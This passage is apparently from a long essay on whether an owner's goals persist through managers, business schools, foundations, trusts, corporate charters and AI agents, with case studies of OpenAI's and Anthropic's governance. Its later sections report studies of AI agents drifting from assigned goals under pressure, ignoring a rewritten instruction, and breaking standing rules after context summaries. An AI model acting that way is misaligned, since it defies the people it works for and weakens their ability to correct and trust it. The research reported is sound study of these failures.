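Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, measured how much a firm's behaviour depends on its individual managers. They tracked slightly over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American firms between 1969 and 1999, covering about 600 firms. Because these managers had changed firms, the study could separate a manager's usual behaviour from a firm's. Adding the managers' identities to a model that already accounted for the firm, the year and the firm's circumstances raised the share of variation in firms' behaviour it explained by a little over four percentage points on average. The gain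 was about 11 points for the number of acquisitions and for diversification, 7 for dividends, and 2 for the level of debt.

Managers took a good part of their habits with them to their next firm. One who had run the first firm with one percent more debt than expected ran the second with about half a percent more. Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether the second firm was already changing its policies in the three years before the manager arrived. With few exceptions it wasn't, which makes it less likely that boards had chosen a new policy and then hired someone to match. But firms don't hire executives at random, and the researchers do not claim to have estimated a causal effect.

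Managers who bought other companies and diversified tended to spend less on research and new plant, so some managers seem to prefer growing by acquisition and others from within. The differences between managers are also large enough for selection to act on. A manager at the 75th percentile raised the rate of return on assets by about 3 percent, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by as much.

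But managers can differ in style without differing in goals. Bertrand and Schoar could not determine from their data whether the differences come from preferences, skills or opinions. *Managerial Style and Attention* (Dessein and Santos) shows in theory that small differences in expertise can be enough. In a complex environment, a manager who knows slightly more about one task gives it more attention, and firms can end up very different as a result. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) finds that a firm's exposure to market-wide risk also follows individual managers, and traces part of the difference to whether a manager's first job began in a recession. That might reflect caution about methods, or a lasting wish for safety, which would be a goal.

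### What business schools pass on

The best evidence that a goal can spread through training comes from *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025), which compared firms that appointed their first chief executive with a business degree to similar firms that never had one. It covered about 1,300 such appointments in listed American firms and 2,366 in Danish firms. Five years later, workers' earnings were about 6% lower in the United States and 3% lower in Denmark than they would otherwise have been. The return on assets was about 1.5 percentage points higher in both countries. Sales, employment, investment and productivity had not detectably changed.

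Firms in trouble might appoint business graduates and cut pay for other reasons, so the researchers looked at cases where the previous chief executive had retired or died. The results were similar. They also used the fact that American boards with more business graduates were much more likely to choose a business graduate when a chief executive retired, though the makeup of the board had not been linked to differences in pay beforehand. Excluding Danish firms whose chief executives were related to their predecessors or successors did not change the results, so the effect isn't just due to professional managers replacing founding families.

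Managers with business degrees changed who received the firms' money rather than making the firms better at something, which suggests that business schools taught more than technique. When demand for a Danish firm's exports rose for reasons outside its control, managers without business degrees shared the gain with workers, and a 10% rise in profit per worker went with a 1.1% rise in wages. Under managers with business degrees, wages did not move. Neither group cut wages when demand fell. Managers with economics degrees had no similar effect, and the effect was larger for Danish managers who took their business degrees after 1980, when teaching put more weight on shareholder value. Within a year of appointing a manager with a business degree, companies also began to mention shareholder value and cost-cutting more often in their annual reports, and they continued to do so even when a manager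 without a business degree later took over.

It is less certain whether the schools change people or attract those who already think this way. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022) tested this using the influence of role models on Danish students' choice of degree, and concluded that the education itself was responsible. The 2025 version leaves the question to a companion paper. This matters less than it seems for the spread of goals among firms, because either way a board that hires a business graduate gets someone who shares less with the workers.

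The goal spread widely, but the firms that adopted it did not grow faster. Between 1989 and 2016, the proportion of employees of listed American firms who worked under a business graduate rose from 35% to 55%. The firms that appointed one did not gain market share or survive more often, so selection among firms can explain little of the rise. Fashion probably explains more, because once one firm had appointed a business graduate, others of similar size in the same industry and region became more likely to do so. In Price's terms, nearly all of the rise is transmission, not selection. Shareholders' resources may have grown faster even though the firms did not, because shareholders received higher dividends and share buybacks, which they could invest elsewhere.

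The result may instead mean that the schools produced managers who served the owners' existing goal more faithfully, rather than giving firms a new goal. Shareholders presumably liked profit all along, and the new managers stopped sharing what earlier managers had been willing to share with workers. If so, some of the kindness in present-day firms may depend on managers who depart slightly from what owners want. This reading fits a world of obedient AI uncomfortably well, because an AI that does what its owner wants would share a windfall only if the owner wanted it to.

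AI advisers could spread methods faster than consultants or business schools do, since rival owners may be asking the same few models the same questions. If they also make it easier to see what rivals do and earn, the experiments with students suggest that competition would get harsher. AI advisers could also change owners' goals, even though an adviser with intent alignment in principle leaves them alone. Many owners have only a vague idea of what they ultimately want, and someone who asks how to run a foundation well is leaving the adviser to decide what "well" means. If advisers usually take it to mean growth, owners who started with different purposes could drift towards that one, as the annual reports did. One could test this by asking owners what they want their resources for before and after a year of such advice. A change in how they invest would not show that their goals had changed,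 because they might only have found a better method.

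## Can a company, trust or foundation keep its founder's purpose?

A founder who doubts that heirs and managers will share a goal can try to make that goal legally binding by leaving the fortune to an organisation that can exist indefinitely. If this worked perfectly, the organisation's purpose would never change, so its transmission term in Price's equation would be zero. How much of the world's capital served the founder's purpose would then depend only on competition.

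### What continues when the members change

In the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone compared a corporation to the Thames, which stays the same river although its water is always changing. The law treats a corporation's successive members as one person, so the corporation keeps its property, contracts, debts and charter when a director dies or a shareholder sells. Its routines usually last too, because experienced staff teach them to newcomers.

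A company's aims have no such protection. A typical American charter allows any lawful business, so a bicycle maker can sell its factories and go into insurance. The directors decide what the company is for, so its purpose depends on whoever elects them. A firm can remain a single interactor for a century while the goal it serves changes several times.

Outsiders may also try to rewrite a charter. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature tried to take over Dartmouth College by changing its charter, but in 1819 the US Supreme Court ruled that the charter was a contract the state could not alter. Justice Joseph Story pointed out, however, that a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it, and states have routinely done so since.

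### Tying a later board's hands

The legal arrangements that founders use differ in who can undo them and who can go to court when a later board ignores them. The table shows the rules that usually apply, using Delaware law for the companies and the purpose trust.

| Device | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause in a company's charter | The board together with a majority of the votes, or more if the charter requires it | Shareholders |
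| Shares with extra votes | Usually nobody without the holders' consent | The holders |
| Public benefit corporation | The board together with a majority of the votes | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company |
| Charitable trust or foundation | A court, or the trustees within limits the founder set | Mainly the state's attorney general |
| Purpose trust without beneficiaries | Whoever the trust's terms name, or a court | Whoever the trust's terms name, or someone a court appoints |
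| Danish foundation that owns a company | The foundation's board, with the state's approval | A state supervisor |

A purpose clause is weak because the people it is meant to restrain can usually repeal it. Courts could once treat a contract outside a company's stated purposes as void. Delaware has largely abolished that rule, though a shareholder can still ask a court to block such a contract.

Extra votes are harder to remove, but they protect a person's control, and that person may change their mind. They have become more common. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed their shares in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks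 by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This is poor evidence that founders with secure control run companies better, because the founders who can insist on extra votes are the ones whose shares investors most want.

The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In practice this is more like a permission than a duty, because only shareholders can sue and a court will accept almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors strike. In 2020 Delaware lowered the share of votes needed to give up the status from two thirds to a simple majority.

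A founder who puts property in a trust gives up ownership of it to trustees. In a private trust, the beneficiaries can hold the trustees to its terms. English law lets adult beneficiaries end the trust and take the property if they all agree, but American courts usually refuse if that would defeat one of the founder's important aims. The law traditionally stopped private trusts from lasting much longer than a lifetime plus 21 years, but Delaware and several other states now allow perpetual ones.

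Charitable trusts have always been allowed to last forever, so a trust can outlast its purpose. Under the doctrine of *cy-près* (from the Norman French for "as near as possible"), a court can redirect a charitable gift whose purpose has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful. The Boston abolitionist Francis Jackson left money to turn public opinion against slavery. After abolition, a Massachusetts court allowed it to go towards educating freed slaves.

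Courts are much less willing to act when a purpose is merely wasteful. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth about $10 million for the needy and other good causes in Marin County, a rich area near San Francisco. Within a few years they were worth more than $250 million. The foundation in charge wanted to spend some of the money in poorer places nearby, but in 1986 a California court refused to allow it. The ruling kept the money very close to her purpose, but this protection is available only for charitable purposes, so an owner who wanted nothing but growth couldn't use it.

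Courts long rejected most trusts that had a non-charitable purpose and no beneficiaries, because nobody could enforce them. Delaware now permits such trusts by statute and lets the founder name an enforcer.

### Foundations that own companies

Denmark has the best evidence on what happens when a firm's owner is bound to a purpose for generations. Foundations control about a quarter of the country's hundred largest companies. These foundations have no shareholders or members of their own, and their founders cannot take back what they gave.

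*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish firms with foundation owners did about as well as others. Economists might expect such firms to do badly, since nobody on the foundation's board profits personally from good management and no outsider can buy control. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that firms with foundation owners survived longer, replaced their managers less often and carried less debt. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

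Longer survival can matter as much as faster growth. Suppose, using invented rates, that foundation-owned firms grow by 6% a year and 1% of them fail each year, while other firms grow by 7% and 3% fail. The total capital of the foundation-owned firms then grows by 4.9% a year, and that of the other firms by 3.8%. A cautious kind of owner could therefore hold a growing share of capital without ever having the fastest-growing firm.

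One problem with this comparison is that founders tend to give foundations firms that have already succeeded, which would make foundation ownership look good even if it had no effect. Many foundations must also keep the firm, so part of the extra survival comes from a rule against selling. A firm can also survive without keeping its founder's purpose, and these studies did not measure whether the purpose lasted.

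The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and left his brewery to it rather than to his son, with whom he had quarrelled. The foundation still funds science and controls the company, but it has relaxed a rule about strategy that was holding back growth. Its charter used to require it to own a majority of the company's shares. In 2007 it lowered this to a quarter, as long as it kept a majority of the votes. The change made it easier for the company to issue new shares and buy a large part of a rival brewer the next year.

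It is less clear how closely a foundation should supervise its company. Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann found that firms performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers. The foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk reduced that separation in 2025, after the company had lost ground to a competitor. It replaced the company's chair and most of the independent directors. The new chair was the foundation's own chair, a former chief executive of the company.

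### The Ford Foundation and the pull of the wider population

Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, started the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. The family then used it to avoid losing the motor company to estate taxes. The foundation received most of the company's shares, all of them nonvoting, and the family kept the voting shares. The family's special shares have carried 40% of the votes since the company went public in 1956. The foundation had sold all its shares by 1974.

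The Ford family kept control of the company but lost its influence over the foundation's money. In 1976 Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, resigned as a trustee of the foundation. In his resignation letter, he called the foundation a creature of capitalism and complained that this was hard to see in anything it did, and even harder to see in the universities it funded.

The Ford Foundation is a weaker example of betrayal than its reputation suggests. Its charter committed it to scientific, educational and charitable purposes for the public welfare, which covers nearly everything it has done, and Henry Ford left no detailed instructions. The trustees departed from the family's outlook, but nobody had written that outlook down. They and the staff had to decide what "public welfare" meant, and most of them came from universities, government and the professions.

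A simple model shows how recruitment can move an organisation's aims without anyone intending it. Let *d* be the distance between the average outlook of a board and that of the population from which it recruits. Each year a fraction *m* of the trustees leave. Because trustees choose people somewhat like themselves, newcomers on average keep a fraction *k* of the board's distance. A year later the distance is

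$$d' = (1-m)\,d + m k\, d = d\,[1 - m(1-k)].$$

If a tenth of the trustees leave each year, and newcomers' aims differ from the wider population's by 80% as much as the current board's do, half of the founder's original difference is gone after 34 years. This takes about 14 years if newcomers keep only half of the difference, and well over a century if they keep 95%. The board always drifts towards the wider population, and it drifts fastest when the founder's aims were unusual. Aims fade in the same way between parents and children, except that a board, unlike a parent, can choose its successors.

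Jacobsen avoided much of the problem by letting the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters choose the Carlsberg Foundation's directors from among its own members, since scientists generally think that science deserves money. Turnover poses little risk to a founder's aim if it is already common among the people from whom directors are recruited. An owner devoted to growth might be in a similar position, since boards could recruit from business, where that aim is widespread.

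### When the board has the power and the staff can leave

A board can have full authority over a purpose and still lack the people and assets needed to carry it out. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the sale agreement put an independent board in charge of its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states sold pension holdings in response, and Fortune (2026) puts the total at almost $1 billion. Unilever could not easily remove the board's members, but it owned the business, and it sold the Israeli operation to a local firm that kept the ice cream on sale.

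OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a stronger formal arrangement. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a profit-making subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, according to TIME. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He returned four days after his dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

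Nobody had amended OpenAI's purpose or beaten the board in court. But the nonprofit did not own the staff's skills, and many employees had a financial stake in the subsidiary's growth. If they had left, the directors would have kept the charter, the computers and the contracts, but much of what made the company valuable would have moved to Microsoft.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced the final version in *Built to Benefit Everyone* (2025). The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and a right to more shares if their price rises enough.

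The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, so shareholders cannot vote out the people responsible for protecting the mission. The attorneys general also obtained a condition that the directors consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Without the attorneys general as outside enforcers, the nonprofit might have given up control.

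The arrangement depends heavily on who sits on the foundation's board. At first nearly the same people ran the foundation and the corporation, though the foundation agreed that within a year at least two of its directors would not sit on the corporation's board. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the change, so slowing the corporation down could leave the foundation with much less money for its other work.

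OpenAI has also changed how it words its purpose. In its 2016 tax filing, it said it wanted to benefit humanity, unconstrained by a need for financial return, and to share its plans openly. It soon dropped the line about openness. By its 2024 filing it had also removed the reference to financial return, leaving only the aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. These edits did not necessarily change anyone's conduct, but imperfect copying of a purpose produces successive small changes like these.

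Founders have little power to object, because donors usually have no right to enforce a charitable purpose once they have given the money away. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its original nonprofit mission. A federal court dismissed the case in May 2026 after a weeks-long jury trial, and Musk planned to appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

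### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to make its directors answerable to someone other than shareholders. Its charter commits it to building and running advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 Anthropic explained that being a public benefit corporation let its directors weigh the public interest but did not make them accountable to the public. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special Class T share that lets it elect a majority of the board.

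Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped draft the trust's terms as Anthropic's outside lawyers, and they describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their successors, for one-year terms, after consulting the directors and the chief executive. The company can enforce the trust, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but the people the trust is meant to benefit cannot. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required size grows over time. As loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, so outsiders could not check the details.

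Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 left the trust's four seats on the seven-member board in place but changed who elects the other three directors. Previously, common shareholders elected two of them and preferred shareholders elected one. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, a company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to elect all three. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders had never held extra voting power before.

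The Class F share carries no claim on profits, and new stock cannot dilute it. As Lichtenberg explains, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep the same voting power. Public shareholders together can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

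So neither dissatisfied public shareholders nor a hostile bidder can easily redirect the company. If the Class F share counts towards the supermajority that can rewrite the trust, outside investors cannot reach that supermajority without the founders either. But the founders' power can also work against the trust. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four directors, the "designated" director, and send the decision to a vote of employees. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* If the employees sided with the founders, the designated director and the founders' three directors would make four, a majority of the board.

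Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to defeat their board, whereas Anthropic's staff have a formal vote on one decisive board seat. That vote might prevent a similar crisis, but it also gives a say over the company's purpose to people whose wealth may depend on its share price.

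The balance is due to change as the founders leave. The Class F share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, while the Class T share has no expiry date. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against takeovers. At that point the purpose will depend mainly on trustees chosen by earlier trustees, as in the recruitment model.

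Turnover has been fast so far. Of the five trustees whom Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil Shah, was among the four serving in October 2026. That is equivalent to roughly 40% of the board leaving each year. If newcomers differ from the population they come from 80% as much as the existing board does, half of the board's difference would disappear in about eight years. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who had founded an AI alignment research organisation. The three newer trustees are a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. But the trustees' careers don't show what they would do in a crisis, and the founders may have wanted broader experience.

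The prospectus also covers the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. But "responsible" development for the long-term benefit of humanity is nearly as broad a purpose as the Ford Foundation's, which is public welfare. A board could sincerely say it was following the charter if it delayed a powerful model for years because it might be dangerous, and so could the next board if it released a similar model at once to keep a less careful rival from releasing one first.

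## Does an obedient AI preserve its principal's goals after the principal is gone?

Anthropic's mission is broad enough that each new board could interpret it differently. A founder could try to avoid this by leaving an AI in charge of the money under a *mandate*, a standing instruction that the AI follows without new orders. An obedient AI can preserve the founder's goal just by acting on it, without having to roughly share it as an heir would. This still counts as transmission in Price's equation, because what matters is the goal the capital serves at the end of the period.

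Intent alignment doesn't determine what an obedient AI would do after its principal dies, because the principal no longer wants anything. The AI could obey the principal's words, the principal's probable wishes, or whoever now has the password for changing its instructions.

### Who can employ an AI after its owner dies?

Under ordinary agency law, an agent's authority generally ends when the principal dies. Even a durable power of attorney, which continues if the principal loses mental capacity, ends at death. The principal's property then goes to executors and heirs, who can switch the AI off. A mandate that outlasts the principal therefore needs a trust, a company or a similar legal vehicle to own the assets and run the AI.

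People normally run such vehicles, but the legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed a way for software to run one instead. The owners of an American limited liability company, known as its members, can agree to almost any way of governing it. A founder who is the only member could adopt an agreement that makes the company follow a program's decisions, and then resign. Statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that the agreement could override this rule in some states, or that two such companies could avoid it by owning each other. Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, argued that software could control ordinary corporations too, and that governments would struggle to prevent it because they compete for companies' registration fees. Critics reply that courts are unlikely to interpret laws written for human owners as allowing this.

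American states are moving in opposite directions. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a proposed law that would let AI agents manage companies. According to *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026), a business under such a plan might need only one human. That person alone could redirect the business if they could change the AI's instructions.

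Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists Tennessee as a fourth. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue against giving AI even the kind of personhood corporations have. Such bans would leave a founder's plan mostly intact, because the trust or company is the legal person and the AI only works for it. A Missouri House bill goes further and would void any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager, but human trustees could presumably still approve whatever an AI proposed.

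### Why copying could be nearly perfect

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed case that AI could preserve a goal. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would make it feasible to pursue a fixed, complex goal for millions of years, though they do not claim that anyone is likely to do so.

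Writing preserves a founder's words but little of the judgement behind them. In one proposal, an AI could question the founder at length about hard cases, and the institution could then store that AI as the authority on what the founder meant. The AI could be preserved with almost no loss, because comparing copies corrects most errors. If random damage independently corrupts 1% of the digits in each copy, a majority vote among three copies gets about 0.03% of the digits wrong, and a vote among five about 0.001%. Storing the copies far apart also protects against fires and earthquakes.

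Storing an AI exactly doesn't stop it from changing as it learns, and it has to learn to manage anything. New experience could shift its values if they are connected to the rest of its thinking, as people's values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose keeping the original unchanged and using it to check later systems. For an important decision, the institution would start several fresh copies, give them the relevant facts in different orders and compare their verdicts. If the verdict changed with the order, that would suggest something other than the goal was deciding it. The AIs doing the daily work would defer to these copies, and the institution would often reset those AIs to a state it had already tested.

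If an AI could be reset perfectly, its founder's unusual aims would never fade, just as they wouldn't on a board whose new members differed from the wider population as much as the old ones did. Assadi similarly argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that people's successors often disagree with them about values, but an AI need not age or die, and resetting it might undo any change in its goals.

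Finnveden and colleagues think the argument about storage is solid but are less certain about alignment and drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. But their estimate of millions of years also assumes that the institution has uncontested military and economic power. Such an institution could run slow, expensive checks and even halt research that might unsettle its values.

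Such caution would slow an endowment's growth, so it could fall behind less cautious competitors. If its checks held its growth to 5% a year while a rival grew by 6%, its size relative to the rival's would halve about every 73 years. The endowment could keep its goal intact and still control an ever smaller share of the world's capital.

### A seed bank without its founder

Suppose a botanist leaves a collection of seeds from wild relatives of wheat and rice to a charitable trust, with $40 million to maintain it. An AI runs the freezers, invests the money and answers requests. Its mandate is to keep every sample alive and to send free seeds to anyone who wants to grow them. Two trustees hold the password for changing the mandate.

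Thirty years later, one of the grasses has become a destructive weed, and a stranger asks for a sack of its seeds. Under the founder's instructions, the AI must send them, but she would almost certainly have wanted it to refuse. A harder case arises if laboratories learn to regrow any plant from a record of its DNA. Running the freezers then uses money that could save species still dying out in the wild. She may never have decided whether she cared about the seeds themselves or about what farmers could do with them.

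If fresh copies of an AI that knew its principal all give the same answer, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because identical copies share any misunderstanding. Majority voting corrects damaged digits because each copy is damaged independently, but identical AIs can easily be wrong together. An outside judge would need a way to tell a sensible adaptation from a changed goal, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes this as an open challenge with no standard test.

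The password creates a different problem. If the trustees' successors change the mandate to maximising income, an AI that obeys them will start selling seeds to the highest bidder. The AI is working as intended and nobody has misread the founder, but the money no longer serves her goal. Trust law forbids the change, so her protection depends on someone who can take the trustees to court, not on the AI's obedience. She could have made the mandate impossible to amend, but then nobody could have corrected the mistake about the weed.

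The model itself will also need replacing. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. A new model may interpret the same instruction differently, and even at 18 months each, a mandate that lasted a century would pass through more than 65 models. A provider may also change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The trust could keep its own copy of a model with downloadable weights, but that model would fall further behind its rivals every year.

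*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the model changes but the instructions stay the same. The researchers gave three models the same written persona, memories and rules, then pressed them to break the rules in scenarios from 12 regulated fields. The full experiment, including controls, took 5,760 runs. Google's Gemma complied 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek's model 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. Replacing Gemma lowered compliance by 2.5 percentage points with DeepSeek and 3.3 with GLM, slightly more than chance would explain. The difference between DeepSeek and GLM could be due to chance.

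Every model promised strong compliance beforehand in every run, so asking the models would not have revealed these differences. The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no detectable effect on the other two models. A founder who leaves a long letter about her values therefore can't assume it will influence every future model.

Small misreadings of the founder's text need not add up over a century. They don't carry over if every new model works only from the original text, but they can if each model also learns from its predecessor's records. The same can happen in a family when each generation learns the founder's wishes from the one before.

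### Keeping a goal through a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. A standing instruction told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and no stock served both goals. The researchers then used emails and news articles to push the agent towards the other goal, without ordering it to change. They scored drift as the fall in the share of available money invested in stocks that served the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. For example, a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2.

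When the instruction just stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Telling the agents that this was their only goal and to ignore the other one significantly reduced drift in every case.

A second test resembled the foundation that grows first and gives its money away later. The agents had to pursue profit to grow the fund, then switch to cutting emissions once it was large enough. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted afterwards, mostly by failing to sell stocks they already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64.

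The models probably drift because they imitate the behaviour already in their record. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, most models drifted much less. The models drifted more as the filler included more examples of an agent giving nonsensical replies, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. If larger agents have the same weakness, a mandate to get rich first and do good later is riskier than a mandate to do good all along.

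Newer models resist pressure much better but can inherit drift from a predecessor. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found that every model except the older GPT-4o mini barely drifted from its goal over 30 rounds. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in its direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably recovered. Recovery was better in a simulated emergency room, where the task was simpler. A new AI at the seed bank might do best to read the mandate without its predecessor's logs, but it would then have to find out for itself which freezers are unreliable.

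The researchers also simulated a new password holder taking over. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they rewrote its instruction to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. This persistence would be a poor safeguard for a founder's goals, because the agents may not have noticed the change. If so, they would overlook a court's legitimate amendment as easily as a thief's.

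The newest result is more encouraging. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built 3D video games from scratch in runs averaging about 1,000 model calls. A language model reviewed samples of three models' work and found that 96% to 100% of it still served the task, and that the agents kept to the goal through the end. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its initial plan less closely in the last quarter of the work, but all the sampled work still served the goal, so the changes look like sensible adaptation. However, the agents worked for hours rather than decades, and nobody was pressing them to build something else.

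An agent that works for longer must repeatedly summarise its own record, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models standing rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while it was still in view, but after a summary they did so in 30% of cases. Keeping the rule in the system message, a part of the instructions that the software does not summarise, prevented the loss. Summaries raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules particular to one organisation, but by only 6 for safety rules that models tend to follow anyway. A founder's unusual wishes would be more like the organisation's particular rules.

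Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found a related pattern in agents that write software. They told GPT-5 mini to favour speed over repeated security checks, while comments in the code argued for security. By the ninth of twelve tasks, it was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. It drifted much less when the instruction favoured security and the comments argued for speed. Not every model drifted towards caution, since Grok Code Fast 1 stopped protecting privacy under pressure.

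Trustees drift towards the outlook of the people their board recruits from, and AI agents may likewise drift towards the values their developers trained into them. A mandate to preserve seeds would probably fit those values better than a mandate to grow at any cost. If many founders left their fortunes to the same few models, the founders' goals could shift in the same direction, regardless of how different they were at first or which had grown fastest.

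## Do takeovers replace one owner's goals with another's?

A company can pursue its founder's goal for decades and then stop after a single sale. The buyer installs new directors, and an AI with intent alignment starts working for them as faithfully as it worked for the founder. If the shares are widely held, this can happen even if the company's managers object. The *market for corporate control* is the buying and selling of the power to direct companies, including through bids that managers oppose. Mergers are the most common way for listed companies to disappear, though most mergers are friendly.

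### A low share price as an invitation

The legal scholar Henry Manne set out the idea of a market for corporate control in 1965. *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control* (McChesney, 1999) explains that economists then thought companies merged to save costs or gain market power. Manne argued that control is valuable in itself. He assumed that a company's share price closely follows how well its managers run it. The further the price falls below what better managers could achieve, the more someone can gain by buying enough shares to choose the directors, changing the company's policy and waiting for the price to recover.

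Suppose a paper company has 100 million shares and could earn $100 million a year. Investors want a return of 10%, so the company could be worth $1 billion, or $10 a share. But its managers waste $30 million a year, and investors expect them to continue, so the shares trade at $7. A bidder offers $9, a premium of 29%, and buys the whole company for $900 million. Once she ends the waste, it is worth $1 billion. She gains $100 million, minus the costs of the bid, and the old shareholders gain $200 million.

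If the managers are excellent but spend the $30 million on protecting rainforest, the shares again trade at $7, and the same bid makes the same profit. McChesney notes that Manne never specified how new managers would make a company more valuable. Cancelling the rainforest programme would raise its value as much as fixing the paper machines.

Because a bidder has to pay a premium, a company can give away some of its profit before anyone could gain by buying it merely to stop the giving. If a bid has to be at least 30% above the market price to succeed, that limit is about 23% of profit. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *M&A at a Glance* (2026), the average premium for American listed companies was 41.6% in the year to July 2026, which would raise the limit to about 29%. The limit is lower when a bidder expects other gains, such as savings from closing one of two head offices, because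 it can then afford to pay more.

Generosity to workers uses up this margin quickly, because wages are usually much larger than profits. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, describe a typical firm that sells $100 worth of goods, pays $70 in wages and $20 for materials, and keeps $10. If it paid its workers 5% too much, its profit would fall by $3.50 and its market value by 35%. If it instead put half its profits every year into projects worth half what they cost, its value would fall by only 25%. Slightly overpaying workers could therefore attract a bidder sooner than investing half the firm's profits badly.

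### How a hostile bid works

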